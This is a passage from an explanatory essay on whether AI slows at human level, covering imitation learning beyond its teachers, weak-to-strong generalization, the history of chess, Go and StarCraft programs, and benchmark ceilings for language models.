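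### Chess programs that learned from weaker players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models, called ChessFormers, learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time. The researchers did not give them the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

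At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its teachers.

Most of the improvement from low temperature came from a few positions. Over 100 games by the 1000-capped model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players may play sensibly for a long time and then blunder at a decisive moment. If they blunder in different positions, choosing the most common move avoids most of the blunders.

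Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's result to a lack of diversity. In positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games, they found that players' choices varied less as the rating cap rose. They hypothesize that random mistakes explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between 1500 and 2000. If so, most 1500-rated players would be missing something that 2000-rated players understand, and a vote among them couldn't supply it. Gains from imitation would then be smaller when the people being copied are more skilled.

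The evidence for this is weak. The measure of diversity leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. None of the three models got clearly above 1500, and a simpler possible explanation is that a model of this size can't play better than that without being shown the board, no matter which players it copies.

Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, has since trained a larger imitator on games by stronger players. The model has 210 million parameters and learned from 1.07 billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800. It always plays the legal move it scores highest, and it reached a rating of 1837 on a scale set by Stockfish, which is not directly comparable with Lichess ratings. Further training on games between players rated at least 2200, a minimum 400 points higher, raised the model's rating by 53 points to 1890. The margin of error is about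 30 points for a rating based on 1,000 games. Badanin then made 14 versions that each imitate one top player, but calls the model they started from the strongest of all.

An imitator can also fall well short of the people it copies. The proofs assume the model copies its teachers perfectly, but a strong player works out many moves ahead before choosing one, and this model has to choose at once. If better teachers are harder to copy, progress by imitation could slow before models reach their teachers' level.

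Similarly, sampling many of a model's answers to a mathematics problem and keeping the most common one can raise accuracy considerably, by 17.9 points in one well-known case. But *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites research in which the gain from this kind of voting fell as a model got better at answering on the first try.

Zhang and colleagues found that low temperatures also helped language models answer reading-comprehension questions. They warn against overinterpreting these results, because removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

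### Learning from specialists

Voting is only one way for a group to outperform its members. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways. Denoising cancels out scattered errors, selection takes each answer from people who know the subject, and generalization combines what different people know into an answer that none of them had.

They tested all three on an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, linked by 54,500 facts. They took its structure from a real database and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no model could have seen the facts before. They then trained a language model on paragraphs written by simulated experts, who each knew part of this world, and tested it by having it complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

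In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief about each of the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 such experts got more than 80% of the facts right at a temperature of zero. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 disagreed with one another. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy was close to a single expert's, as Proposition 1 implies.

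Selection works even when the uninformed agree with one another, provided that people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues prove a condition for two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_x$ be the reward an expert earns on question $x$, and $g(a|x)$ the share of the text on that question that comes from $a$. A model that draws its answers in proportion can beat both experts only if

$$E\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big]>0$$

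Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 70%. If each specialist writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates their writing scores 82%, beating both without any change in temperature. Proposition 1 doesn't apply because it assumes that every expert contributes equally to every question. If both write equally about each subject, the model scores 70%. If each writes 80% of the text on the other's subject, it scores 58%, less than either of them. Cunningham suggests that the people who write most about subjects such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscience may know least about them.

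In the selection experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the invented world but knew some parts better than others. The experts wrote mostly about the parts they knew, and with enough of them, the model answered almost perfectly.

Generalization was much harder. Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows who governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts and on up to 80,000 two-step facts, each of which one expert knew in full. Then they asked it two-step questions that no single expert could answer.

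The model learned the single facts almost perfectly, but it got only 34% of these questions right. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type gets 20%. Rephrasing the training text in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate step, it got more than 60%. Writing the step turns the problem back into selection, since somebody in the group knew each half.

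Abreu and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect generalization. A model can memorize every two-step fact separately, or it can store the single facts and combine them as needed. Combining takes less storage once there are more two-step examples than single facts, not counting the fixed amount of storage needed for the ability to combine. With 80,000 examples and 54,500 single facts, a model biased toward simple solutions should have learned to combine them, unless that fixed amount is large. The score of 34% suggests that it is, or that the bias is weak. The conditions were also favourable, because the experts in this experiment wrote nothing false.

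### Patterns that no person has noticed

Abreu and colleagues leave what they call skill discovery out of their framework. Two of the five mechanisms Cunningham proposed in 2023 are closer to skill discovery. His other three (noise, specialization and interpolation) correspond to their denoising, selection and generalization.

A café bill shows how interpolation works in Cunningham's model. Ana knows that soup, bread and coffee cost 12 euros together, and 9 without the coffee. Ben knows that all three cost 12, and 10 without the bread. Neither can work out the price of the soup alone, but anyone who reads both their notes can work out that it is 7. Cunningham's real examples are less clear-cut. GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, which made up 0.02% of its training text, so it could presumably tell Catalan speakers things that nobody had written in Catalan. When he wrote, Cunningham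 had not found a specific question that a language model could answer and no person could.

The fourth mechanism is better priors, the assumptions a learner uses to fill gaps in its data. Suppose old records of the night sky contain a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. A model that learns to predict the records might pick up the cycle. Users who ask it where Venus will be on a certain date will still get a prediction of a person's answer, mistakes included. But if they give it the start of an observation log to continue, it may predict what the observer would really see. Cunningham knew of no clear case of this in language models, but simple statistical formulas have beaten experts at some medical judgments since the 1950s.

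The fifth is tacit knowledge, which people use when they recognise good work that they couldn't produce. A model that has learned their judgments can search for work they would rate higher than anything they could make. Cunningham mentions a model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, although he couldn't tell whether the human writers were aiming for the same thing. That model learned from ratings as well as examples, so it wasn't a pure imitator.

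### Students stronger than their teacher

The imitators described so far mostly gained by learning from many people. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied a student with a single teacher much weaker than itself. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI more capable than themselves, and used a small language model as the teacher in place of a person.

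They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. For comparison they also trained the large model on correct answers. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct answers}-\text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student would have scored 90% with correct answers, the PGR is 0.5.

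On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on answers from a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct answers. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even if the teacher disagreed. On chess puzzles, the weakest teachers produced almost no gain. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

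Burns and colleagues point out that unlimited training on a teacher's labels should produce a student that copies the teacher perfectly and is therefore no more accurate. The students in their experiments outperformed their teachers because they copied imperfectly, and the larger students reproduced fewer of their teacher's errors. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes.

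Pretraining on vast amounts of human writing had already given these students most of the ability they showed, and the weak teacher only had to indicate which task to do. The experiments therefore don't show a model outperforming the best people it learned from. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis that a strong model without pretraining fails to learn from a weak teacher because the teacher's labels are too noisy.

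Other theorists have worked out when a student beats its teacher in models much simpler than GPT-4. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) find that in linear regression the student beats its teacher only with a moderate number of labels, because it learns too little from fewer and also learns the teacher's noise from more. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) includes a similar warning against training the student for too long.

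A student's proportional gain over its teacher can grow as the teacher improves, the opposite of what the chess experiment suggests. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) describe a setting in which the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's. Ignoring the constant, a teacher with an error of 0.1 produces a student with an error of 0.01, and a teacher with an error of 0.01 produces a student with an error of 0.0001. In other settings they find a smaller gain or none.

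How far an imitator can outperform the people it copies probably depends on what kind of mistakes those people still make. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) presents an analysis in which a student can filter out its teacher's noise, but the teacher's blind spots limit what the student learns. Similarly, *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that if noise dominates the teacher's error, a student can always improve faster with more data than its teacher did. Imitation could therefore take a model well past experts if their remaining mistakes are mostly noise, but the model would stop close to their level if those mistakes are mostly shared blind spots.

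Experimental results have improved too, though only on small models so far. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat preference dataset. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

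### Long tasks and missing demonstrations

Most of these results concern single answers. Mistakes matter more in a long sequence of steps, as *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows for an expert who makes them at random. If the expert makes a mistake on 1% of steps, about 37% of 100-step recordings contain no mistakes, but only one in 23,000 recordings with 1,000 steps does. After an early mistake, the rest of a recording may show situations a flawless expert would never reach, so it teaches little about flawless work.

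Sriraman and colleagues prove that, for a learner with only such recordings, the number of examples needed to perform as the expert would without the slips grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner can instead make its own attempts and ask the same error-prone expert what to do at each step, the number grows roughly with the square of the length. A learner trained only on an archive of text can't ask the writers such questions. These results fit Kosoy's suggestion that a month of coherent thought may be much harder to imitate than an hour, and mean that denoising may work less well for research projects than for exam questions.

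On some tasks, people rarely succeed, so an imitator has few good examples to copy. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) asked people to control robots remotely in tasks such as moving a plate of eight round tomatoes without spilling any. The operators succeeded in at most 10% of attempts. An AI coding agent then wrote software that corrected risky commands, for instance by limiting how far the plate could tilt, and the operators' success rate rose to 70–90%. Robots trained on recordings of these assisted attempts succeeded 60–70% of the time with the same software running. They still learned by imitation, but from better examples than people could have given unaided.

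A robot can also work out what its teachers were trying to do and look for a better way to do it. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li et al. used demonstrations to estimate how close each situation was to completing the task, and rewarded a robot arm for progress. The arm finished in 11 seconds, ten times faster than one that copied the demonstrated movements. The speedup came from the reward, so this counts as a new training signal taking over from imitation.

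### Which standard each mechanism can reach

Transcendence corresponds to the strong standard, which means beating the best single person. Cunningham thinks reducing noise and combining specialists can easily meet every standard except the super-strong one, which requires matching the best person on each question. To meet that standard, he thinks an imitator needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge.

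Perfect selection would match the super-strong standard but could never beat it, because every answer would come from somebody in the group. Denoising can beat the standard on numerical questions, where one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. It can't do so on questions with a fixed set of answers, because a vote can only return an answer that somebody gave.

| Mechanism | Highest standard within reach | What it depends on |
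|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Strong; super-strong for some numerical estimates | People make different mistakes |
| Selection | Strong; can equal super-strong | People write mostly about what they know |
| Generalization | Super-strong | The model combines facts instead of memorizing them |
| Better priors | Super-strong | The model's assumptions fit the world better than people's do |
| Tacit knowledge | Super-strong | People judge better than they produce, and something searches for what they would rate highly |

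## What happened when game programs passed the best humans?

Games have the longest record of AI progress both below and above human level. Some game programs learned by copying people and others did not, so comparing their histories also helps to show whether copying affects progress around human level.

### Chess programs that did not copy people

For most of its history, computer chess involved little learning. Programmers wrote rules for judging a position, such as how many pawns a bishop is worth, and the program searched possible moves and replies for the line leading to the best position. The rules contained human knowledge, but the program did not imitate human games, and it could become stronger just by looking further ahead. The slowdown view therefore gives no reason to expect these programs to slow down at human level.

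AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), from a research group that studies the future of AI, gives ratings for three dates. In 1957 a program that was probably the first to play complete games had an Elo rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. Garry Kasparov held the human record at the time with 2851, and Magnus Carlsen later raised it to 2882. In July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558. The average gains per year, before and after programs passed the best human, are

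$$\frac{2902-800}{2006-1957}\approx 43 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3558-2902}{2020-2006}\approx 47$$

On these figures, chess programs improved slightly faster after passing the best human than before.

But the result depends heavily on the choice of machines. The rating of 800 comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, for which AI Impacts found no source. The two later ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association. According to the forum post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the association's list starts in 1984 with a home chess computer rated 1631, and ratings rose by an average of 58 points a year from there to Rybka. One could also date the crossing to 1997, when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The post rates Deep Blue at 2900, a figure its author calls a bit arbitrary, and winning one match does not prove a higher rating.

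| Starting point | Program that passed humans | Points a year before | Points a year after, to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 program, about 800 | Rybka, 2006 | 43 | 47 |
| 1984 home computer, 1631 | Rybka, 2006 | 58 | 47 |
| 1957 program, about 800 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 53 | 29 |

The last row compares a supercomputer with later programs on home computers, so it exaggerates the slowdown. None of the rows suggests a long stall at human level. A reader of the forum post described the ratings of each year's best home program as a fairly straight line, apart from a bump around 2008 to 2011. The author thinks the bump is specific to the Swedish list. But the data are too rough to rule out a moderate change of slope.

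Computers also became much faster over these decades. To separate the effect of hardware from that of software, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* took Stockfish 8, a 2016 program, and repeatedly halved its computing power. Its rating was 1903 with 4,300 positions per move, 2802 with 68,000, and 3302 with 17.5 million. So the first four doublings added about 225 points each, and the next eight only about 63 each.

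That looks like a sharp slowdown close to the rating of the best humans. It can't come from copying humans, because Stockfish 8 did not learn from human games. The author compared the result with a similar experiment on an older program, Houdini 3. Houdini's gains fell below 70 points per doubling only above 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish's fell below that level at about 1 million. So the point where returns diminish seems to depend on the program.

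Software mattered too. Stockfish 8 would have played at about Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer. The programs on sale for home computers did not reach that level until about 2006.

Ratings far above human level also mean something slightly different from ratings below it. In November 2026, Stefan Pohl, who maintains a rating list for chess programs, fixed Stockfish 19's rating at 3905 and used it as the reference point for all the others. He calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because programs this strong have no realistic rating on the human scale. The ratings measure how programs do against one another, so comparing this figure with the 3558 of 2020 would not give a valid rate of progress.

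### Other games, and a test that is not a game

Most other games have no continuous ratings that go back far enough to compare the pace of progress before and after human level, but there are rough dates for when programs entered and left the human range.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and reached the top human level in 2017. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are weak evidence, but in October a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the newer one should win more than half.

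Draughts is the only one of these games in which programs have reached the limit of the game itself. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates that programs took about 38 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, reaching it in 1994. Thirteen years later, researchers had a program that nobody can beat (Geller, 2007, *Checkmate for checkers*). Progress against a perfect opponent had to stop there, although Grace notes that a program might still get better at beating weaker players. This limit comes from the rules of draughts. In a slightly simpler game it might have been right at human level, and progress would then have levelled off there even though copying had nothing to do with it.

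*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. The starting date is uncertain because it relies on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and the end point is a win against one strong professional.

The one comparison from outside games is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program gets five guesses at what each photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets beginner level at a 19% error rate, the median for five people who tried the test. It sets trained human level at 5.1%, the error rate of the better of two people who had studied the categories. The best program's error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015, so programs went from beginner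 to trained human level in three years.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | about 21 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 (trained person) | 3 |

These times are mainly evidence of how wide the human range is. A program that takes 30 years to cross it may have improved steadily, or slowly for 28 years and then quickly for the last two, as roughly happened in Go.

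ImageNet is the only case in the table where AI Impacts reports slower progress after human level, and it is also the one where programs learned from answers that people had given. That fits the view that progress slows at human level. But an error rate of 4.5% left little room for improvement, and some of the remaining errors may have been mistakes in the labels, so the slowdown may be due to the test itself.

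### AlphaGo copied people first

Go was much harder for computers than chess. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn in Go, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program that searches every possibility can't look as far ahead. In 2015 the best Go programs played like strong amateurs.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how AlphaGo changed that. They first trained a neural network to imitate people, using 29.4 million positions from an online Go server, played by people ranked 6 to 9 dan, the upper end of the amateur scale. The network predicted the human move in 57.0% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups.

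A network that played the moves it predicted, without looking ahead, had an Elo rating of 1517. On the same scale, a program that had reached 2 dan on the server had 1298, one that had reached 6 dan had 1929, and Fan Hui, the European champion, had 2908. The network was therefore probably around 3 dan, well below the people it had learned from.

The researchers then switched the training signal from imitation to self-play. Imitation had taken about three weeks, while self-play took one day and about 1.3 million games. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate people, a lead of at least 240 Elo points. Without any search of its own, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. An earlier network from another project, trained only to imitate people, had won 11% against Pachi.

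Adding 240 points to 1517 still leaves the network more than 1,100 points short of Fan Hui. The full AlphaGo made up the difference with search and with a second network that judged positions. The researchers measured what each part contributed:

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Human-trained network alone | 1517 |
| The same network with search | 2416 |
| The same, plus a judge of positions trained on self-play games | 2890 |
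| The same, spread over many machines | 3140 |
| Fan Hui | 2908 |

The search tried promising moves and played the game to the end many times. It added about 900 points with no training signal beyond human moves, since the fast program that played out the games had also learned from people. So looking ahead is another way to play better than a program that only imitates people. It works in Go because a computer can follow the rules exactly and count the score at the end.

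The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 still relied on imitating human play to suggest moves. Silver and colleagues found that its search did better with suggestions from the network trained on human games than with those from the stronger self-play network. They suspect this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training to win had narrowed the self-play network's choices to a single best move. Self-play was used to train a network to evaluate positions, using 30 million positions, each from a different game.

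### One network design, trained two ways

AlphaGo mixed the two signals, so its results don't show what each could do alone. The following year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind made a much cleaner comparison in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and never saw a human game.

AlphaGo Zero has one network, which gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search uses these estimates to explore 1,600 continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked without searching. The program plays itself using the moves that the search finds. Training then adjusts the network to pick those moves without searching and to predict the winner more accurately. A better network makes the next search stronger, so the training examples keep improving, whereas the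 quality of a set of human games is fixed.

The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design on human games and gave it the same kind of search. That version played better at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours.

The human-trained network was still better at predicting human moves. It picked the move a professional had played in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. Even after 40 days of training, a larger self-play network reached only 51.3%. The self-play network was still much better at Go, and training it to imitate people would have counted many of its best moves as errors. The paper's text also says that the human-trained network better predicted who won professional games. But the paper lists prediction errors of 0.207 for that network and 0.177 for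 the self-play one, so the self-play network appears to have predicted winners more accurately.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. It found several corner sequences that professionals commonly play, used some of them for a while, and then played previously unknown variations more often. It was late to learn ladders, a way of capturing stones that beginners are taught in their first lessons. Silver and colleagues report that learning "progressed smoothly throughout training". After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version 100–0.

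A program that starts by imitating human games can still go well beyond human level. AlphaGo Master started that way, but otherwise used almost the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, and it beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89–11. Human data may have held Master back, but Master also used some hand-written features that AlphaGo Zero did not, so we can't tell from the match why Master lost.

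The ratings of AlphaGo's four versions show roughly how fast it passed through the top of the human range. The dates below are match dates, except for AlphaGo Zero's, which is the date it was announced.

| Version | Date | Elo | Gain per month since the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | October 2015 | 3144 | |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | March 2016 | 3739 | 119 |
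| AlphaGo Master (beat leading professionals 60–0) | January 2017 | 4858 | 112 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5185 | 36 |

The pace of improvement hardly changed between a program that could beat a 2-dan professional and one that the best players in the world could not beat. Improvement slowed only afterwards, well above human level. The non-event view predicts this, but the evidence for a trend is weak because one company made all four programs, ran them on different hardware, and changed their design along the way. In one test, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points. The ratings also come mostly from programs playing each other. Self-play alone would have made them unrealistically high, so the team included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

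### AlphaStar needed human examples

StarCraft II is a video game in which each player builds an economy and an army in real time and sees only part of the map. A program has around $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before the game is won or lost. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play it.

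AlphaStar also began by imitating people. It trained on 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3500, the top 22%, on a scale similar to Elo. The researchers then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6200, which raised its win rate against the strongest program built into the game from 87% to 96%. StarCraft has three playable races, and the researchers trained a separate agent for each. Against people online, the three agents trained only by imitation earned ratings of 3947, 3607 and 3544. Their average, 3699, is higher than the ratings of 84% of ranked players, but only about 200 points above the cutoff for the first set of games and about 2,500 below the cutoff for the second.

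The agents then trained by reinforcement learning for 44 days. When tested after 27 days, they were in the top 0.5% of ranked players. The final agents had ratings of 6275, 6048 and 5835, above 99.8% of ranked players.

The final agents did not pass the best humans, though. They ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 players on the European server, which still leaves up to 180 people ahead of them. Their average rating was also below 6200, the minimum for the games in the selective stage. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), quotes the professional Dario Wünsch, who found that the program's control "doesn't feel superhuman", and Grzegorz Komincz, who could still spot weaknesses in its play. An earlier version had beaten Komincz 5–0, but under looser limits on how fast it could act.

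The researchers also tested how much AlphaStar depended on human games, using only one map, one race and much less training. On the rating scale, a program that does nothing scores zero and the game's own "very easy" opponent scores 418.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None, only reinforcement learning | 149 |
| Only imitation | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting away from human play | 1400 |
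| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1540 |

Without human examples, reinforcement learning did worse than the easiest opponent in the game. Starting from a program that imitated human players helped, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points unless the researchers kept pushing the program back towards human play.

Vinyals and colleagues explain this with the example of an agent that has learned to win with ground troops. If it builds aircraft instead and uses them clumsily, it will lose more often, so the agent will learn through trial and reward to avoid aircraft, even if using them skilfully would work better than ground troops. Human games contain the whole series of steps that makes aircraft worthwhile, but the series is so long that an agent acting at random has almost no chance of stumbling on it.

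Ordinary self-play had a further weakness in StarCraft. Strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent may learn to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat an older one. The researchers therefore created a league of almost 900 saved players, some of which had trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) later trained stronger agents on recorded human games alone. Its methods included offline reinforcement learning, which learns from the outcomes of past games without playing new ones. The agents won 90% of their games against the earlier imitation agent, a lead of about 730 points on the rating formula that Vinyals and colleagues used. If that lead carried over to games against people, the agents would be rated near 4400, still far below the final AlphaStar.

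### Did copying level off inside the human range?

In both Go and StarCraft, programs that only imitated people ended up well inside the human range, and rewarding the same programs for winning made them much stronger. The chess models trained on games between weak players fit this pattern, since they ended up at most a few hundred rating points above those players. These results support the slowdown view's claim that a change of training signal matters.

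The level at which the imitators stopped is harder to interpret. AlphaGo's imitator was around 3 dan, though it had learned from players of at least 6 dan, and on the slowdown view progress should slow near the level of whoever produced the training data. The imitator still had better play to copy, so a more likely obstacle, as with the chess imitators, is that the network had to choose each move without looking ahead. Adding search closed most of the gap. With search, the human-trained network was nearly 500 points above a program that had reached 6 dan, which is roughly the level of its teachers.

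Neither team pushed imitation as far as it would go. In the AlphaGo experiments, a wider network predicted 55.9% of human moves, against 55.4% for the version used in the match, yet it won 67% of the games between them when both played without search. Imitation was evidently still bringing gains when the researchers moved on. The experiments measured the strength of only particular imitators, and showing that imitation had levelled off would require testing a series of larger and better ones.

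The timing of the switch also explains why progress in Go did not pause at human level. AlphaGo's developers added self-play while the imitation-trained program was still an amateur, so much of the program's strength already came from self-play by the time it met professionals. If they had relied on imitation alone until it stopped producing gains, computer Go might have plateaued for several years. Both views are therefore compatible with what happened. The non-event view correctly describes the visible record, though the slowdown view may be right about how imitation alone would have progressed.

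### What makes games unusual

AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but Silver and colleagues list a good deal of knowledge that they built in: the exact rules, which let the search work out the position after any series of moves; a way of scoring every finished game; a network suited to a square board; and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change what a position means. They say their method applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see everything.

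Game programs could also practice far more than people can. A person who played one game of Go an hour, day and night, would need about 560 years to play the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in three days. AlphaStar's training ran 16,000 matches at the same time for each of its 12 agents, or 192,000 in all. A company can't do the same with drug trials, because each takes years and nobody can simulate a patient accurately enough to replace one. Success is also harder to judge in fields such as law, where two experts may disagree about whether an argument is good. A program that learns to please one of them has not necessarily become better at legal work.

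StarCraft keeps some of these advantages, with exact rules, a simulator and a clear winner. But its hidden information, enormous choice of actions and long wait for a result made human examples essential, and after 44 days of very large-scale training AlphaStar was still behind the best players. If a task outside games resembles StarCraft more than Go, a new training signal may have to build on human examples for longer, and AI may move through the top of the human range more slowly than AlphaGo did.

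## Have language models slowed down as they reached expert level?

Language models now outperform experts in some fields and trail them in others, so we can test both views against their record. This record is harder to interpret than that of Go programs, because a stronger Go program can keep winning more games, while scores on many language model tests stop rising near human level for reasons unrelated to how the models learn.

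### Tests with a built-in ceiling

If people supply the answers to a test, their disagreements limit how high anyone can score. *TasteBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict which of two foods a panel of untrained tasters would rank higher. The median taster agrees with the rest of the panel on 65.0% of pairs, and the best model scores 66.1% on the same pairs. The panel's rankings are inconsistent enough that even a perfect judge of flavour would score only about 82.5%.

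A model can also lose marks for a correct answer when it is graded against experts who are wrong. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scored models on how often they agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's model Fable 5 scored 60%, while the estimated agreement among people is 77%, so the researchers' mistakes aren't what holds current models back. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may be doing little better than chance.

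Other tests run out of questions that models get wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. Later models can gain at most 2 points on that tier of FrontierMath, however much better they are at mathematics.

Some limits come from the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people are already close to the best possible result at some important tasks, such as forecasting political events, because chance decides so much of the outcome. If an event has a true probability $p$ and a forecaster says $f$, the expected value of the usual error measure, the Brier score, is

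$$p(1-p)+(p-f)^2$$

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. If the true probability is 70%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, someone who says 60% scores 0.22, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who halves a 10-point error improves only from 0.22 to 0.2125, which is easy to mistake for no progress.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. On a difficulty-adjusted score where lower is better, the superforecasters got 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, got 0.101. The institute projected that if the models kept improving at the same linear rate, they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, progress should flatten at about that level. But a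 plateau there would not show that copying people had held the models back, because the test's answers come from real events and the plateau could reflect the limits of prediction.

### An index built from many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or ECI, avoids most of these ceilings by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The method resembles the one that examination boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematics tests. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a question has difficulty $b$, the chance of a correct answer is

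$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $a$ describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With $a=1$, a model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right 50% of the time. As with Elo ratings, ability can keep rising evenly while the scores bunch up near 100%, and harder questions can measure the models that come next.

The ECI scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and no score on it corresponds to expert level. The index can therefore show only whether the pace of progress changed during the years when models passed experts on many of the underlying tests.

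Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up, with the best models gaining about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that values from before 2023 are very uncertain. Going from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would take two and a half years at the earlier pace and 16 months at the later one.

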